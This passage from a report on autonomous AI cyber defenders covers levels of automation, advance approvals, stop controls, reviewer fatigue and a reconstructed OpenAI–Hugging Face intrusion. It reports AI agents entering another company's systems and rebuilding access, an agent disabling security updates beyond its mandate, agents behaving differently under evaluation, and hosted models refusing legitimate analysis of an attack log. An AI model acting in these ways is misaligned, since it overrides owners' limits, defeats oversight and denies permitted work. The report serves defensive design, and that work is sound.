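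Other restraints would remain. Most cyberattacks do repairable damage, and a government still has to decide whether to answer one with missiles. Two companies' defenders could wreck each other's networks and those of a few bystanders without bringing two countries closer to war. The historical record is therefore good evidence that cyberattacks don't easily lead to war, but we can learn little from it about how far an automatic exchange would go before people took over.

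An automatic strike most endangers peace when it could hit a power grid, a hospital or a military network during an existing crisis. The government that was hit would have little time to find out whether it faced an attack or a malfunction, and an apology might not convince it. OpenAI needed its records of what its agents had done to show that the July intrusion was an accident. A state that had struck a rival's military network by mistake would have to show that rival similar records, and might refuse because they would reveal how it gets into such networks.

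## Which actions should a machine take alone, and which need a person?

A company has to decide before an attack which actions its automated defender may take alone, because nobody will have time to settle the question during one. Published schemes for dividing authority between software and people use different labels but are mostly similar. They let software take quick, reversible steps on its owner's systems and require a person to decide on anything drastic or anything that affects someone else's machine.

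### Levels of automation

Researchers often divide automation into numbered levels. *CAI Fluency* (2025) adapts the six-level scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0, a person works without tools. At level 5, which is still an aspiration, AI handles every security task in all conditions. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) has five levels for the teams that watch a company's network. At its level 2, software proposes a response and waits for an analyst to approve critical actions. At level 3, it carries out defined tasks itself and involves analysts only in exceptional cases.

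The same level number can mean different things. In *CAI Fluency*, level 3 means that a system can run a complete attack sequence in a narrow, well-defined situation, while in the other scheme it describes what analysts let the software do. A very capable defender may still have to ask before it acts, so a buyer learns little from an advertisement for a "level 4" product.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) avoids some of this confusion by giving a level to each action instead of to the whole system. At level 0, a person does the work. The table shows the other four levels.

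| Level | What the software does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Advises a person, who decides and acts | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| 2 | Acts once a person has approved that particular action | Isolating a live server that nobody can restore automatically |
| 3 | Acts within limits that a person set in advance, and a person can stop it | Blocking an address for a limited time |
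| 4 | Acts alone, and people find out afterwards or not at all | Sorting and ranking alerts |

Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether people mean level 2 or level 3. Some decisions stay with people at every level, including changing the defender's limits, retraining its model and switching off a security control. An attacker who influenced the retraining could teach the defender to treat an intrusion as normal.

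### Government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice on AI agents, issued in May with the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. It makes the system's designers or operators, not the agent, responsible for deciding when an action needs a person's approval. A person should approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending traffic out of the network or deleting important records.

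The same advice recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out any agent able to disconnect a live server. Later that month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published more permissive advice on AI for cyber defence. The directorate accepts that AI may run several response plans at once at machine speed, and limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". But it also says a person should approve "high impact or state-changing actions", and even blocking an account changes the state of a system. Its two recommendations are compatible only if people can approve small, reversible changes in advance.

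After the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that companies should give agents more autonomy only as their confidence in those agents grows.

### Military rules

Armed forces divide authority largely by network. US joint doctrine separates internal measures, which a unit takes on the network it defends, from response actions, which affect other systems without their owners' permission. A response action needs its own military order. A 2012 presidential directive, leaked by Edward Snowden, required the president to approve any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious economic harm. The defence secretary could act alone in an emergency if there was no time to get approval. President Trump replaced the directive in 2018 with a classified one that reportedly lets the defence secretary approve more operations.

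These rules determine which person gives the order, and they barely cover software that acts without a person's order. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review some weapons, but it expressly excludes cyber capabilities. Dotterrer and colleagues note that rules of engagement and operational authorities assume human judgement, and they expect that armed forces will have to revise them. They also cite research suggesting that an agent can sometimes comply with the spirit of the laws of war without a person in the loop, and may avoid mistakes that people make under stress.

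Like the military, a company can make the edge of its network the limit for what machines do alone. A general can seek authority to act beyond that limit, on a foreign server, but no chief executive can authorise a break-in, however urgent the case. The US programme of August 2026 requires officials to approve each operation in writing.

### The tests that recur

Five questions come up repeatedly in these schemes: whose system the action would affect, whether the defender can undo it, how many machines and people it would affect, how good the evidence is, and how much time there is.

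Ownership comes first because the other answers cannot make up for it. A brief, harmless entry into a stranger's server is still an entry.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because a mistake is tolerable if someone can undo it. He would let software isolate a live machine on its own, within preset limits, only if the machine can be restored automatically and its owner has tested this. Otherwise, a person must approve each isolation.

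Whether an action needs a person can depend on its scope, since revoking one credential may stop one program but revoking all of them may stop the company from operating.

Under the threshold rule, the evidence an action needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. Ghanem also considers whether anything independent can check the defender's judgement. In DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, programs working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. Tests can show whether a patch works, but no comparable test shows whether an unusual visitor is an attacker. The defender also has to weigh signals together. Each early probe of Hugging Face was too weak a signal to reach the threshold for referral, according to a SANS article by someone who helped write an industry post-mortem.

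How urgent a case is depends on how long a competent person needs to review it. If damage will come sooner than that, Ghanem says the owner must either approve the action in advance or not give the defender that power, so urgency alone is never a reason to let it act.

### How advance approval works

An accountable person can approve actions in advance, when there is time to think, so that the software can take them quickly and repeatedly without further approval. The table gives an example, with invented numbers, for the machines that process datasets at a company like Hugging Face.

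| Part of the approval | Example | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named action | Isolate a dataset-processing worker | The defender choosing a harsher measure |
| Condition | The worker has used a false credential, or two separate detectors have flagged it | Action on one weak signal |
| Limit on number | Five workers an hour | One bad rule stopping the whole service |
| Limit on duration | An engineer reviews each isolation within 30 minutes | Forgotten measures |
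| Expiry | The approval lapses after 90 days, or when the model changes | An old approval covering a new system |
| Stop control | The engineer on call can cancel the defender's access | A faulty or hijacked defender carrying on |
| Log | Evidence, rule, action and result, stored where the defender cannot edit them | Disputes that nobody can settle |

The owner also has to decide what happens when a time limit expires. A blocked address can become reachable again. An isolated worker should stay isolated, because the intruder may still be on it, and the defender should wake a second engineer if the first misses the deadline. A limit on the number of workers isolated can also be a problem. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 workers, and a defender that could isolate only five an hour would have fallen far behind. The defender should alert a person as soon as it reaches this limit. The approval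 could also let it take one larger step, such as pausing all dataset processing, which would annoy users but delete nothing.

The stop control must be out of reach of both the defender and any intruder who has taken it over. Ghanem argues that the control should not depend on the same model and tools as the defender, because an attacker who has compromised those may have compromised every check built on them. A simple program that counts the defender's actions and cuts its access at a fixed number would do, provided a named person is responsible for that number. Stopping the defender does not undo what it has done. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, therefore lists rollback and restoring the last known safe state alongside kill switches.

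Even a complete log can be useless to a reviewer, because agents' logs are often huge and repetitive, as the joint guidance warns. A reviewer needs a short record of each action, with the full transcript available behind it. The guidance would also bar agents from changing their own privileges and have companies record who granted each permission and when it expires. A reviewer could then check whether the defender had a valid approval when it acted.

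### What automatic containment has achieved

Independent measurements from real attacks are scarce. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a narrow task, handling passwords and keys that programmers publish by mistake. GitHub automatically revokes its own access tokens when they appear in public code. Amazon restricts leaked cloud keys but does not disable them, so programs that rely on them can mostly keep running. In 2023 the security company Palo Alto Networks deliberately exposed Amazon keys on GitHub. It reported that Amazon's restriction took effect within two minutes and that attackers could find such keys within five. An engineer who had to read an email before restricting the key would probably have acted too late.

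Automatic removal can also come too late, as it did for the systems that ran the package from Anthropic's model before PyPI removed it. Microsoft says its own product stops ransomware attacks in three minutes on average, but that average doesn't show how many attacks the product missed or how many harmless machines it cut off.

In April 2010 a faulty update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake an essential Windows file for a virus and quarantine it. Computers around the world kept restarting. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and turned away emergency patients without serious injuries. The quarantine was reversible in principle, but many of the computers had lost their network connection, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Requiring a person to check after the software had quarantined the file on a set number of machines would have contained much of the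 damage.

Waiting for people to act can be just as harmful. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in 2013 the US retailer Target had software that could delete malware automatically, but its security team had turned that function off. The software raised alerts, nobody acted on them in time, and thieves took 40 million card numbers.

### When people approve too readily

A person who must approve every action may stop looking closely. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed a related effect in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to flag. Ghanem cites later work by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts also became less watchful when automation was consistently right, and more watchful again when its reliability varied.

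Attackers already wear people down with repeated approval requests. In September 2022, someone who had obtained an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request for approval, and eventually the contractor accepted one. An intruder could wear down the person supervising an automated defender in the same way, by triggering hundreds of alarms that each need an answer.

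People can approve fewer actions individually without paying less attention. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40% but also interrupted it more often. This fits the case for supervising a defender within limits instead of approving each step, but it is only suggestive because coding is not security work and these users chose their own settings.

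When decisions need a person, the number of requests matters most. To keep it low, the defender can ask one question about an incident ("may I isolate these twelve machines?") and attach its evidence. Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which other researchers found reduces over-reliance on the machine. The owner can also slip in deliberately wrong requests and count how many the reviewer rejects. Suppose one in ten of a defender's requests is wrong, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that 50 requests in a row are all right is only about 0.5%, so an engineer who approves all 50 is almost certainly not reviewing them properly.

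A second AI could do some of the reviewing. The joint guidance suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and that a person also approves those with high stakes. How much a second AI helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the defender. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the defender's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently. Suppose the defender is wrong in 5% of its decisions, and the reviewer misses 40% of those mistakes but only 10% of mistakes from elsewhere. The ratio is then 4, and 2% of all decisions are mistakes that the reviewer misses, compared with 0.5% if the two failed independently. Studies have found that language models tend to make similar errors, but Ghanem's claim about models that build, defend and test the same software remains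 a hypothesis.

Careful reviewers can also reach the wrong answer. On 27 June OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about their agents and decided the run could continue.

### When the defender itself fails

A defender may exceed its mandate while doing what its instructions seem to require. The joint guidance describes an agent that disables security updates because they require restarts and its task is to keep a system running. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its warning about such shortcuts after another incident.

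Access limits are the best protection here, since a defender with no access to the backups can't delete them. For rare, powerful actions, the owner can issue a credential that works once and expires within minutes. Testing is of limited help. Owners can check whether the defender takes a forbidden shortcut in a copy of their network, but according to the guidance, agents may behave differently when under evaluation. Dotterrer and colleagues add that the simulated networks used for training assume complete information, which real defenders never have. Alston & Bird also recommend that lawyers, engineers and executives rehearse their response to a case in which the company's own agent has entered a third party's systems.

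An automated defender may also refuse legitimate work, as hosted models did when Hugging Face sent them its attack log. Access limits don't prevent refusals, so the owner has to test the model on realistic attack data before an incident and again after every update. The owner also needs a simple fallback, such as a fixed rule that isolates a machine without using a model.

An automated defender that is unsure what to do should, by default, apply a mild measure, such as a rate limit, while it waits for a person to answer. Under the joint guidance, an unsure agent should stop and ask a person. That is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but an intruder carries on while a defender is stopped.

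Silent failure is the hardest kind to notice, because a defender that has stopped working looks much like one with nothing to report. The owner can stage a harmless fake intrusion every day and have a separate program raise the alarm if the defender misses it. The owner should also check the defender's reports against the systems themselves, for example by having another program try a key that the defender reports it has revoked. Such a test might have shown OpenAI that one of its stolen keys still worked.

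### The tests applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The table shows who could have decided on each of six possible responses that weekend. An asterisk marks an inference from the five tests and the facts of the attack, rather than a published rule or a recorded event.

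| Action | What the tests show | Who decides | How fast | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate a worker | Own system, one machine, reversible if the owner has tested restoration | The defender, or an engineer if restoration is untested | Seconds* | Control of its own cluster; advance approval |
| Revoke all credentials | Own system, but working services and staff lose access too* | A senior engineer on call* | Within 30 minutes* | Control of its own accounts |
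| Serve false data | Own system, but a real user might see it | The security team chooses the decoys beforehand, and the defender serves them* | Immediately* | US lawyers broadly accept decoys on the owner's machines; advance approval* |
| Contact the cloud host, Modal | Changes nobody's machine, but may disclose private data in the logs* | The defender sends the basic facts and a person telephones* | Minutes* | The company's approval of what it discloses* |
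| Scan the source, a customer's container at Modal | Somebody else's system | A person, once the customer or Modal has agreed* | Hours* | Permission for that target |
| Disable the source | Somebody else's system, possibly with unsaved work* | Modal or its customer | As soon as either responds* | Modal's contract, or the customer's control of its own container* |

Once a public register had led the defender to Modal, the defender would have had no reason to scan the container, because Modal could examine it lawfully and more thoroughly.

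Isolating one worker would have delayed the intruder, but probably not for long. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. The agents shared stolen credentials faster than an engineer with a half-hour deadline might act, which is a reason to automate the replacement. But an automated defender that revokes every credential may also lock out the people responding to the attack, and perhaps itself. Software could instead revoke any single credential it detects an intruder using, within seconds, and wake an engineer to decide about the rest.

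Some of the work that followed was even less suited to automation. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its responders could not tell the agents' leftover test code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. An automated defender allowed to wipe every suspicious machine would have faced the same uncertainty and could have destroyed the evidence before anyone copied it.
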